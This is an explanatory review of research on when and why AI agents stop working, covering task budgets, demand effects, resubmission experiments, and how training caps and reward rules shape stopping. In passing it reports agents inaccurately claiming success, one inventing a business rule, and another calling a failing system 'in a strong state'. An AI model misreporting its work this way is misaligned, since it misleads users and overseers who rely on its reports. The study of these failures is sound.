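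Training improved some of these abilities much more than others. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the puzzles. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5 to about 90 per cent after it learned from worked examples. The share of its ranges that contained the amount actually used rose from 10.5 to only 47 per cent, even when reinforcement learning (training by reward) was added to the examples. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed because the model called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. In tests on small models, estimators trained on one kind of task kept only 17 to 36 per cent of their score on another. A model that has learned to budget for puzzles may therefore still misjudge a research task.

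### A countdown that nothing enforces

Anthropic offers a stated but unenforced budget as a product feature. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown into the conversation as Claude works. Claude uses the countdown to pace itself and to finish in an orderly way, for instance by summarizing its findings. It may exceed the budget if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing the action. A separate parameter sets a hard limit on the output of each request.

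The countdown covers Claude's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' results and its final text. It counts each piece once, although the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. In Anthropic's example, Claude has 100,000 tokens to check a codebase for security problems. It uses 5,000 on reasoning and a first command, which leaves 95,000. The command's output uses 2,800 and the next round of reasoning and commands uses 4,000, which leaves 88,200. Another result uses 1,200 and the final report uses 6,000, so Claude finishes with 81,000 left.

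In that run, Claude stopped itself after using 19 per cent of the budget, but the run doesn't show why. An experimenter could repeat the task with no task budget, with a budget of 100,000 tokens and with a budget of a million, while leaving the hard limits high. If Claude used about 19,000 tokens each time, the stated budget would not be the reason it stopped. If it used more tokens when the budget was larger, even though 100,000 was already far more than it needed, it would probably be treating the budget as a suggestion of how much to use. Anthropic advises developers to measure ordinary use without a budget first, which would provide the baseline.

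When the budget is tight, the feature still doesn't show whether the agent is using the countdown as information or taking it as a suggestion to stop. Anthropic reports that Claude reasons less as the countdown falls, which might be a sensible response to scarcity or a habit of treating a low number as an instruction to finish. The results would also apply only to models that support the feature, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 but not Claude Sonnet 5.

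### When the agent guesses what the experimenter wants

Economists have long worried that people in experiments guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly. They call the resulting bias an experimenter demand effect. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, show why assigning people to conditions at random doesn't remove it:

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in condition 1 − demand effect in condition 0

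The two demand effects cancel only if they are equal, and the treatment may make them differ. In one of their examples, a man would naturally give a stranger $4 out of $10 whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. If the stranger knows, he guesses that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. If the stranger doesn't know, he guesses that the experimenter wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment would therefore measure an effect of $5, although the true effect is zero.

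A stated budget could mislead an experimenter in the same way. The agent may take "You have 20 searches" as a hint to be economical and "You have 100 searches" as a hint to be thorough, even if it needs six searches in both cases.

de Quidt and colleagues' remedy is to create demand on purpose and measure how far it moves people. They told some participants that they expected them to do more than they normally would, and others that they expected less. If people lean towards what the experimenter seems to want, and the explicit message is stronger than any hint in the original instructions, their natural behavior lies between the two results. In experiments with about 19,000 people on eleven standard tasks, these messages moved behavior by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. A stronger message, that participants would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, moved it by 0.6.

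An experimenter could add the same messages to a budget experiment. Suppose that with a stated budget of 20 searches, an agent makes 10 when the prompt adds that we expect it to search less than usual, and 13 when the prompt adds that we expect more. With a stated budget of 100, it makes 20 and 28. The true effect of the larger budget then lies between 20 − 13 = 7 and 28 − 10 = 18 searches. Since the lower figure is above zero, the agent's guesses about the experimenter's wishes can't explain the whole increase. Suppose instead that the agent made 8 and 18 searches with the small budget, and 15 and 60 with the large one. The range would then run from −3 to 52, and the whole increase could be a demand effect.

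The range may well be wide for language models, because developers train them to follow prompts. In another part of its study, Ramp had models decide whether a separate agent should get more budget, and added a brief recommendation from "a colleague". GPT-5.4 made the right decision 84 per cent of the time when the advice was good and 20 per cent when it was bad. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy changed much less, from 64 to 52 per cent, partly because it approved nearly everything. An experimenter would therefore need to measure the range separately for each model.

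Experimenters don't always need to remove the demand effect. De Quidt and colleagues note that an experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, and that the response to what the employer seems to want is then part of the behavior under study. A company that will always show its agent a budget is in this position and needs to know the agent's full response to the number. An experimenter who wants to know whether the agent's weights alone lead it to stop at enough, without being asked, has to separate out the part of that response that comes from guessing what the operator wants.

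## Could the agent have gained anything by continuing?

In Anthropic's example of a task budget, Claude finished a security check with 81 per cent of its tokens left. If a longer check would have found nothing more, a maximizer would have had no reason to continue either, so the early stop needs no special explanation. An experimenter has to find out what more work would have achieved before asking why an agent stopped.

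### Why a flat curve is ambiguous

Suppose an agent has to find out when every bridge in each of 100 towns was built. It gets 40 towns right with a cap of 50 tool calls per town, and still gets 40 right with caps of 100 and 500, so its success rate is flat across budgets. The agent may have reached its capability ceiling, perhaps because the missing dates exist only in paper archives. Or it may stop at about call 30, when it could still find more dates, and never use the larger budget. The setup may also hold it back, for instance if its search tool fails on half of the local history sites.

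The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a setup can flatten a curve, including turn caps, timeouts, poor handling of the context window and too few chances to revise an answer.

It helps to plot success against both the work the agent did and the work it was allowed to do. If the agent makes 400 calls under the cap of 500 and still gets 40 towns right, the extra calls aren't helping. But if it makes 30 calls under every cap, the experiment hasn't tested whether extra calls would help. Google's search agents without the budget display were in the second situation, so their results are weak evidence of what another 50 searches would have found.

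### Resource limits and data limits

Psychologists studying attention faced a similar problem, and in 1975 Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow distinguished two kinds of limit on human performance. *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening* explains that a task is resource-limited if performance depends mainly on how much mental processing a person devotes to it, and data-limited if it depends mainly on the information available. A hearing test is close to purely data-limited, since concentrating harder doesn't let a person hear a tone below their threshold. Most real tasks fall in between.

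*Course Handout* (Smith, 2003) describes the curve that Norman and Bobrow drew to relate performance to resources. Below a minimum amount of resources, nothing happens. Performance then jumps to a base level and rises. It may level off until the person reaches a second minimum, then start to rise again. Finally, data become the limit, and more effort no longer improves performance.

Only the last flat stretch is a capability ceiling, but an experimenter who tests a narrow range of budgets could mistake an earlier one for it. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. An experimenter who compared budgets of 5 and 20 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would have found none at either budget.

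The curve also leaves out what the person is trying to achieve. Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, added this with two equations:

D = d(STP, Pᵢ)

S = min(D, R)

D is the amount of resources the task demands. It depends on STP (the features of the task and the person) and Pᵢ (the level of performance the person intends to reach). S is the amount the person supplies, which equals D unless the available resources, R, run out first. In one of their examples, someone counts the roosters and hens in a barnyard. The light and the person's skill at telling the birds apart are fixed, but the person decides how much attention to give the job.

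Navon and Gopher point out that the intended level may be the data limit, since nobody gains by aiming higher than is possible. It may also be lower, if a lower level is worth more to the person overall. When an agent stops below its cap, the experimenter knows that the observed S equals D, but can't tell whether D is low because the agent reached a data limit or because it aimed for less.

For an agent, the data include what the model knows and what its tools can reach. In the patient-advocacy benchmark, Vasudevan and colleagues found that agents mostly failed to finish because they didn't find the route to the required outcomes. When the researchers supplied a verified route, the share of cases meeting every requirement rose from 29.8 to 91.5 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0 to 97.2 per cent for Muse Spark 1.2. The researchers therefore doubt that a larger action budget would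 help the models that stop early.

That may be too pessimistic, because an agent can use resources to get data. A person in a hearing test can't make the tone louder by trying harder, but an agent that doesn't know the route can make more enquiries. Resources mattered in this benchmark too, since Gemini 3.7 Flash met every requirement in only 10.6 per cent of cases when the researchers turned its reasoning down. To learn whether the agents that stopped early would have found the route, someone would have to make them continue.

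### Sending the agent back to work

Experimenters can test whether continuing would have helped by waiting until the agent ends its run, asking it to go on with everything left as it was, and scoring each later answer. The agent that dated all three of its town's bridges in six calls has nothing to gain from the 14 calls it had left, but there is a lot to gain for the one that stopped with a partial list of sixty bridges.

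If the later answers are better, the agent had not reached its ceiling when it stopped. If they are no better, it may have been at its ceiling, or it may have repeated its answer without seriously trying to improve it.

McFadyen and colleagues ran a large version of this test, although their purpose was to measure capability. They used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

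- Terminal-Bench 2.0: 86 jobs at a computer's command line, with a cap of 10 million tokens per run
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software problems, with a cap of 30 million
- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems, with a cap of 10 million
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions from many disciplines, with a cap of 5 million
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, scored against criteria that physicians wrote, with a cap of 10 million

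Each model did each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without, for nearly 24,000 runs. All runs used one simple scaffold, which replaced older messages with a summary when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.

In most evaluations, a run ends when the agent submits an answer. Here the agent could submit up to 999 times, and the scaffold prompted it to consider whether its approach was likely to be correct, then refine its answer or try something substantially different. Without feedback, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. After three or more submissions in a row, a second model compared them and ended the run if they were equivalent.

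The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose from the first submission to the best result, averaged over the models. The last column gives the share of runs without feedback that ended because the agent was repeating itself; the rest ran out of tokens.

| Benchmark | Average gain | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Ended by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 94% |
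| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 66% |
| HealthBench Hard | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 92% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 98% |

Ninety per cent of the gain came within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and within 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

The researchers also measured what bigger budgets added beyond the ones that other evaluators typically use. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million also added 0.3. These curves are almost flat, yet both benchmarks showed large gains after the first submission. The agents found their better answers early, within the usual budget. So a flat curve can coexist with a first answer that the agent could have improved, and an agent allowed only one submission would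 have stopped well short of the plateau. (The two HealthBench figures aren't quite comparable, because the gain from resubmission counts a run as a success once its score reaches 0.38, so a small improvement near that line counts in full.)

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam gained about 12 points each from budgets beyond the usual ones, with wide variation. To decide whether a curve was still rising at its cap, McFadyen and colleagues calculated

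growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

and called growth of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens weak. By this rule, a curve has flattened if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. All six models were still rising on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, so their scores there are lower bounds on what they can do. But the rule is sensitive to a few runs. Each model did only 60 FrontierMath runs per condition, so one late success adds 1.7 points and is enough to make the curve count as rising.

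### Extra tries and extra knowledge

Repeated guessing can raise an agent's score after its first submission, so a gain doesn't necessarily mean that the agent gave up something by stopping. Suppose an agent answers each question with a fresh guess that has a 20 per cent chance of being right. After five guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The best-of-five score has more than tripled, although the agent learned nothing and couldn't tell which guess to keep. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but a model can also guess at other questions.

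Scoring each run by its best submission is therefore generous. When the researchers instead scored runs without feedback by their first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached good answers and then replaced them with worse ones. A small pilot suggested that a language model asked to pick the best submission could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks.

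SWE-Bench Pro was the exception. Models there kept the correct answers they reached, so scoring the last submission did not lower their results. The 12.7-point gain without feedback is therefore the study's best evidence that agents stopped when they could still have improved. The agents produced better patches after an invitation to reconsider, although nobody had told them that their first ones were wrong.

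McFadyen and colleagues also calculated how the success rate would change if they split one long run's tokens among ten short runs, each started from scratch, and counted only the best. It rose from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1 to 78.4 per cent on HealthBench, but by only 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. On the first two benchmarks, much of the gain from continuing may therefore come from having more tries, which a new run provides just as well.

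Feedback causes a different problem because it gives the agent information it lacked when it stopped. An agent told that its answer is incorrect can rule it out and look for another. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The larger figure includes the benefit of reliable marking, so the smaller one is closer to what the agent lost by stopping when it did, though even that figure credits the best of several tries.

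### Solving a task and knowing that it is unsolved

An agent can gain by continuing only if it is able to solve the task, recognize that it hasn't solved it yet, and use further steps well. If it can't recognize that the task is unsolved, it can look content with a poor result when it actually believes the result is good.

A simple rule shows why. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that its answer is right, and g the chance that more work would correct a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth V and the extra work costs c, the agent should continue when

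(1 − p) × g × V > c

If V = 1, g = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should continue whenever p, the chance that its answer is right, is below 0.8. Suppose that chance is actually 27 per cent. More work is then worth 0.37, well above c. But if the agent believes the chance is 85 per cent, it values more work at 0.075 and stops. It stops because it overestimates p, not because it has a low standard of "enough" or a special dislike of effort.

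Such mistakes are common. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared estimated with actual success rates on programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded 35 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 27 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 22 per cent, but agents built on all three systematically overestimated their success. In one illustration, an agent estimated a 72 per cent chance of success before anyone had written code, and another agent that checked the work midway estimated 78 per cent.

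Agents judge their work worst when they get no sign of a mistake. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gave a programming agent tasks in business software. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, mediocre or wrong. Unlike bad code, bad business decisions usually produced no error message. In one case, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code to apply it. The paper suggests, but did not test, that training on code teaches models to consider a task finished once the program runs.

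Checking the work doesn't help if the check is too easy. In the software-deployment benchmark, Wang and colleagues looked at the failed runs that GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had ended themselves. In every one, the agent had run a meaningful test before stopping, but it had tested the wrong thing, used a weaker test than the official one or missed a requirement of the task.

But misjudgment can't explain everything in the data. In 33 runs, the agent stopped and reported only partial success, and 32 of these runs did fail. In these runs, the agent recognized that work remained. It may have faced an obstacle it couldn't remove, run out of ideas, or been willing to settle for part of the job. An experimenter looking for a disposition to settle for enough should start with runs like these.

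Other stops are hard to classify without a follow-up. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was assigned a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had produced a hypothesis and a way to test it, but had done no experiments. It wrote that it was stopping and was "Ready for your next instruction", and scored zero. The study classes this as giving up, but the agent didn't claim to have finished the project, and may have thought the first stage was all it had to do for now. One message telling it to continue would have helped to show whether it had given up.

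Changing only how a system judges completion can also change when it stops. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started runs with some of the work missing but recoverable. When the controller relied on a critic's opinion, 40 of 66 runs ended early without adequate evidence that the task was complete. None of 66 did when a rule required evidence before a run could end, though the rule had other drawbacks. Both setups used the same model configuration, prompt and planning tools, so the early stops came from the completion check.

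An agent can also work too long because it misjudges its progress. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked programming agents from their first edit to the end of the run. In the main settings, a median of 35 to 60 per cent of the steps in successful runs came after the agent had produced a correct fix. Some of those steps may have been sensible checking, since an agent can't know that a fix is correct when it first writes it. But an observer who counted only steps would call these agents persistent, even though they had nothing left to achieve.

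### When more steps make the result worse

An agent that correctly judges its work unfinished can still waste the steps that follow. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to improve a reinforcement learning method. At message 5,245, when returns were close to zero, it predicted that they should improve substantially. At message 7,237, it wrote that its system was in a strong state, although the average return was about 17 and the baseline it had to beat was 3,395. It had persisted for about 2,000 more messages, adjusting a broken approach without comparing it with the baseline, and had gained almost nothing.

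Long runs often go with bad results, but that alone doesn't show that length does harm. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 problems from a mathematics olympiad qualifier. The model finished its reasoning on 56.5 per cent of them, usually after about 4,100 tokens, and got 96.5 per cent of those right. It was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on the rest, and got only 11.5 per cent of those right. Harder problems were more likely to run long, and small models of this type are known to get stuck in loops, so the length may be a symptom of failure. On two easier sets of problems, the model reached at least 95 per cent of its full accuracy after only 256 tokens of reasoning, so further reasoning made little difference there.

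The clearest cases of harm are those in which the same run had a right answer and lost it, as happened on HealthBench. *Termination Lag* also found programming runs in which the agent broke a correct fix by continuing. If h is the chance that more work spoils a right answer, and p is now the true chance that the current answer is right, then continuing changes the success rate by

(1 − p) × g − p × h

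Suppose 70 per cent of first answers are right, and more work corrects 10 per cent of the wrong ones but spoils 5 per cent of the right ones. Continuing then lowers the success rate from 70 to 69.5 per cent. Better first answers make continuing riskier, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. An agent that stopped at its first answer here would be doing the best it could, even though some of its answers were wrong and it could have corrected some of them.

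An experimenter who continues runs past the self-stop should therefore save and score every answer. In this example, the success rate would be 73 per cent if the best answer in each run counted, and 69.5 per cent if the last one did. The agent could still have found better answers when it stopped, but stopping left its user better off, because the final answers would have been correct less often if it had continued.

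## Did limits during training teach the agent when to stop?

An agent that got no reward for long runs during training may learn to stop even when it could still find a better answer. This habit can still be the model's own, but knowing where it came from helps predict what the agent will do on longer tasks.

### How a cap changes what training rewards

Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times and a checker scores each attempt. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Developers cap the length of attempts because memory and computing requirements rise steeply with length, as *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

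Suppose a model has two strategies for a task. The short one takes 10 steps and succeeds half the time. The long one takes 40 steps and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The model makes 20 attempts, ten with each strategy, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. With a cap of 50 steps, five short attempts and eight long ones succeed, so the average reward is 0.65. Each attempt then counts by its distance from that average:

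short: 5 × 0.35 − 5 × 0.65 = −1.5

long: 8 × 0.35 − 2 × 0.65 = +1.5

Training therefore moves the model towards the long strategy. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the direction.)

With a cap of 20, every long attempt ends without an answer and earns nothing. The average reward falls to 0.25:

short: 5 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = +2.5

long: 10 × (−0.25) = −2.5

Training now makes everything the model did in the long attempts less likely, including continuing to work at step 10. This can happen even if the model has no information about the cap. After enough training, the model may almost never try the long strategy. Raising the cap to 50 at that point might change little, because training can reward only what the model tries.

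A cap isn't the only setting with this effect. Some training methods also apply a discount factor, so that later rewards count for less. With a cap of 50 and a discount of 0.98 per step, the two strategies are worth

short: 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.41

long: 0.8 × 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.36

The short strategy wins again, although the cap never ends a run. With a discount of 0.99, the long strategy would win by 0.54 to 0.45. So a small change in a training setting can reverse what the model learns about stopping, and the cap alone would not explain the reversal.

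### Zero reward, length penalties and exclusion

Giving an overlong run zero reward treats it like a wrong answer. This should teach the model to finish within the cap, even if it has to guess. But it doesn't reward finishing even earlier, unless the shorter strategy succeeds more often.

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every step. In the example, the long strategy adds 30 steps and raises the chance of success by 0.3, so it has the higher expected reward only if the penalty is below 0.01 per step. This should teach the model to work longer only when the higher chance of success outweighs the penalty. It should also teach the model to give up immediately on impossible tasks, where every step lowers the reward. A discount doesn't teach the model to give up early, because a failure earns zero however late it comes.

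Developers can also exclude overlong runs from the training update. With a cap of 20, only the ten short attempts would then count. Their average is 0.5 and their successes and failures balance, so training doesn't push the model away from the long strategy, but it doesn't teach the model to complete that strategy either. Exclusion could also encourage a model heading for a wrong answer to keep going until the cap, because a wrong answer before the cap counts against it and an overlong run doesn't.

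| Training rule | Short strategy | Long strategy | What it should teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20, zero reward for overlong runs | 0.50 | 0 | Answer before step 20 |
| Cap of 50, zero reward for overlong runs | 0.50 | 0.80 | Use the better strategy |
| Cap of 50, discount of 0.98 per step | 0.41 | 0.36 | Prefer quick successes |
| Cap of 50, penalty of 0.02 per step | 0.30 | 0.00 | Stop when a step adds less than 0.02 |
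| Cap of 20, overlong runs excluded | 0.50 | No signal | Do the short strategy better |

In all of these cases the cap is fixed and the model isn't told about it, so the cap can teach the model only which lengths are usually rewarded. Lamb and colleagues' models, described above, could read their budget, which varied between runs, so training encouraged them to adjust to it.

An agent may also be trained under a different limit from the one its developers intended. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Turn Limits*, found that a search agent with a context window of 32,000 tokens typically has room for only 10 to 15 turns, because search results fill the window. With that window, a developer could allow 60 turns and still train the agent on runs of 15.

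### How reward rules changed the number of searches

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, May 2026) compared four reward rules under the same cap of four tool calls. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 9,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent searched a local copy of Wikipedia. The researchers then tested it four times on each of 4,125 questions from five collections.

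| Reward rule | What it rewards | Average searches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Right answers, with extra credit for steps that did better than others from a similar point | 1.62 | 47.2% |
| Search-R1 | Right answers only | 1.72 | 49.5% |
| Tree-GRPO | Right answers, compared between branches of the same run | 2.07 | 44.6% |
| IGPO | Right answers, plus any search that made the right answer more probable to the model | 2.99 | 49.1% |

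Search-R1 and IGPO produced almost equally accurate agents, but the IGPO agent searched about 74 per cent more. An observer might call the Search-R1 agent restrained and the IGPO agent thorough, although both started from the same weights and trained under the same cap.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to how each rule assigns credit. GiGPO discounts rewards, so a step gets more credit if it is close to the end of a successful run, which favours short runs. IGPO rewards individual searches, and these rewards make up most of the credit when the final answer is wrong.

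The other results support the explanation for GiGPO better than the one for IGPO. GiGPO led to the fewest searches in four of the five combinations of model and tool-call format tested. IGPO's average number of searches ranged from 1.00 to 2.99 across the same five. Doubling the number of questions in each training batch, from 32 to 64, cut that average from 2.99 to 1.47. Because IGPO's tendency to search a lot depends on the batch size, it is hard to attribute to the reward rule alone.

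The GiGPO agent may have stopped sooner partly because its searches were better and it needed fewer of them, and not only because the discount favoured finishing early. On 2,000 further questions, Zhao and colleagues compared each trained model's queries with those of the untrained model, given the same search history. GiGPO training raised the share of relevant documents found from 40.0 to 49.6 per cent, while the other three rules lowered it slightly. About 40 per cent of the documents the IGPO agent retrieved were ones it had already seen.

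Missing evidence during training also changed how much the agents searched. The copy of Wikipedia that many researchers use lacks documents needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The model trained with Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory or by guessing, and earned the same reward as for a well-researched answer. When Zhao and colleagues tested agents on a complete copy, three of the four trained on the incomplete copy searched less than their counterparts trained on the complete one. IGPO's average fell from 2.99 to 1.67, but Search-R1's rose from 1.72 to 2.23. Huawei Cloud's post-training team (2026) warns in *SearchArt* that noisy or insufficient supervision can lead agents to answer before they have enough evidence.

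### Crossing training caps with evaluation caps

To find out whether a training cap leaves a lasting habit, an experimenter has to vary it separately from the cap used in testing. Zhao and colleagues did this with caps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns for training, and the same four for evaluation. The prompt didn't mention any cap. These are the results for Search-R1, the rule that rewards only the answer:

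| Training cap | Correct, tested at 4 | At 8 | At 16 | At 32 | Average searches, tested at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.3% | 49.5% | 1.73 |
| 8 | 21.0% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 4.01 |
| 16 | 36.0% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 2.52 |
| 32 | 22.1% | 39.1% | 42.8% | 43.3% | 5.40 |

Testing agents above their training cap brought almost no gain. Zhao and colleagues report a gain of at most 0.3 percentage points for any of the four rules. Their detailed results include one gain of 0.5 points, for Search-R1 with a training cap of 8, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

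Like Google's search agents without the budget display, these agents hardly used the extra allowance. The agent trained with a cap of 4 searches averaged 1.72 when tested with that cap and 1.73 when tested with a cap of 32. We therefore can't infer from the flat accuracy what more searching would have found.

Some of the averages suggest a fixed routine. The IGPO agent trained with a cap of 4 averaged 3.00 searches at every evaluation cap, on a mix of simple factual questions and ones that chain several facts together. Most likely, it made exactly three searches nearly every time. The Search-R1 agent trained with a cap of 8 averaged between 4.00 and 4.02 searches when tested with caps of 8 or above. When tested with a cap of 4, its accuracy fell to 21 per cent, as we would expect if it routinely made four searches and the cap often stopped it before it could answer. These two agents are the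 closest real counterparts to the agent in the earlier example that had a fixed habit of 32 calls.

But the average length of the routine didn't rise steadily with the training cap. As the cap increased from 4 to 32, the averages for Search-R1 rose unevenly, those for GiGPO stayed between 1.4 and 1.6, and those for IGPO fell from 3.00 to 2.16. Tree-GRPO's averages were 2.07, 2.04, 1.73 and 2.54. Each combination of rule and cap has only one trained model, so some of this variation is probably luck.

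Zhao and colleagues' summary gives higher search counts for the largest cap, 32 turns, than their detailed results do. In the summary, the Search-R1 and IGPO agents averaged about 8 searches and the GiGPO and Tree-GRPO agents about 4. In the detailed results for training and testing at 32 turns, the figures are 5.40 for Search-R1, 2.16 for IGPO, 1.41 for GiGPO and 2.54 for Tree-GRPO. By either set of figures, the agents stopped far below the cap.

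Zhao and colleagues say that agents can almost always answer questions of this kind within 8 searches, so caps of 16 and 32 rarely mattered. A limit of 4,096 tokens on each response may also have ended some training runs before they reached 32 turns. The experiment therefore shows only that agents don't use a larger cap on tasks that rarely need one. We would expect this whether the agents were following a fixed habit or using good judgment.

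Larger training caps didn't produce better agents either. Accuracy was 4 to 6 points lower with caps of 32 than with caps of 4 for three of the rules, and about the same for Tree-GRPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training on long runs. A developer can't count on getting a more persistent agent just by raising the training cap.

### A short budget can teach a different method

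Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, found a case in which the training budget clearly affected the model even after they removed it. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 900 problems about the roots of polynomials and rewarded only correct answers. The training budget ranged from 128 to 4,096 tokens per answer. They then tested every model with a budget of 4,096 tokens, on new problems of the same kind and on mixed arithmetic, which the model had not trained on.

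On the familiar problems, accuracy peaked at a training budget of 256 tokens and then fell slightly, but on mixed arithmetic it kept rising up to a budget of 4,096. A developer who checked only the familiar problems would have concluded that 256 tokens was enough.

During training with budgets of 128 and 256 tokens, the average reward stayed near zero for a long time. Then the answers suddenly became shorter and the reward began to rise, as the model learned to answer with little working. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, answers grew longer throughout training.

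Xue and colleagues show three models' answers to a problem about the smallest root of 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4 = 0, which is −2. The model trained with a 128-token limit gave only the final answer, which was correct. The one trained with a 256-token limit wrote a short paragraph that wrongly listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, then called −2 the smallest even though −4 is smaller, so the two mistakes led to the correct answer. The one trained with a 4,096-token limit tested possible roots one by one, factored the equation and found the true roots, −2, −1 and 2/5.

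A tight training budget can teach a model to use a shortcut as well as to stop early. The shortcut worked on the training topic but failed more often on others. Giving the model 4,096 tokens in testing didn't restore the longer method, as we would expect from a habit in the weights. The experiment used one small model writing single answers without tools, so it shows that such habits can form, but not how common they are in agents.

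### When models use more than they trained with

*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models keep improving beyond their training budget. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, most of the open models tested gained almost nothing when the budget rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Setlur and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on fairly easy mathematics problems with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The model trained with 4,000 tokens did best when tested at 4,000 but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. They found that this cap biased it towards stopping early with wrong answers. The model trained with 8,000 tokens kept improving when tested at 16,000 and 24,000. At 16,000 it beat the model trained with that cap, which again suggests that training on very long runs is difficult.

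The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to continue. Suppose a run ends within the cap with a wrong answer. Training then makes every token in that run less likely, including the marker that ends the text. Some of the lost probability goes to words like "Wait", which start another check or attempt. If the extra attempt often succeeds, training reinforces it. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong answers, the model's answers stopped getting longer.

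A cap during training can keep the agent from learning to rely on more attempts. If a model makes k independent attempts, each fails with probability p, and the model checks each one perfectly, the chance that all fail is pᵏ. Training can reduce that chance by improving the guesses, which lowers p, or by increasing the number of attempts, k. A tight cap penalizes runs with many attempts, so training has to rely mostly on better guesses.

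The model also has to be good at checking its answers to benefit from budgets longer than those it trained with. Setlur and colleagues compared two tasks on Llama 3.2-3B. Countdown involves combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The model could check an equation more reliably than it could find one, and after training with budgets of 500 to 1,000 tokens, it kept solving more problems at 8 to 16 times its training budget. In long multiplication, where it was poor at checking, 16 times the budget added 2 points at most. After further training on examples that included checking, it improved with longer budgets on multiplication too.

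In their final recipe, Setlur and colleagues trained a model on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a cap of 16,000. The model scored 43.8 per cent on AIME 2025, up from 35.5 before training. Its score was still improving at 32,000 tokens, twice the largest training cap. So a training cap doesn't always set a lasting limit. The effect seems to depend on whether good solutions fit within the cap and whether the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

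Tang and colleagues found something similar in a search agent. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with limits of 60 turns and 40,000 tokens, on questions that required at least four sources. On BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, its accuracy rose from about 30 per cent with 60 tool calls to 33.5 per cent with 100, so the agent must have continued past 60 calls on some questions, although no training run had gone that far. The harder questions are a likely reason why these results differ from Zhao and colleagues' flat ones. Tang and colleagues also first trained their model to imitate successful runs by stronger models, which may have taught it to persist before reinforcement learning began.

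Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about ordinary training, arguing that rewarding only the runs that end within the cap encourages a model to stop near that length. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, ended virtually all its reasoning within 16,000 tokens. But they didn't know how long its training runs had been. They estimated about 16,000 tokens partly from where its reasoning ended, so the match between the two lengths is weak evidence that the cap caused the stopping.

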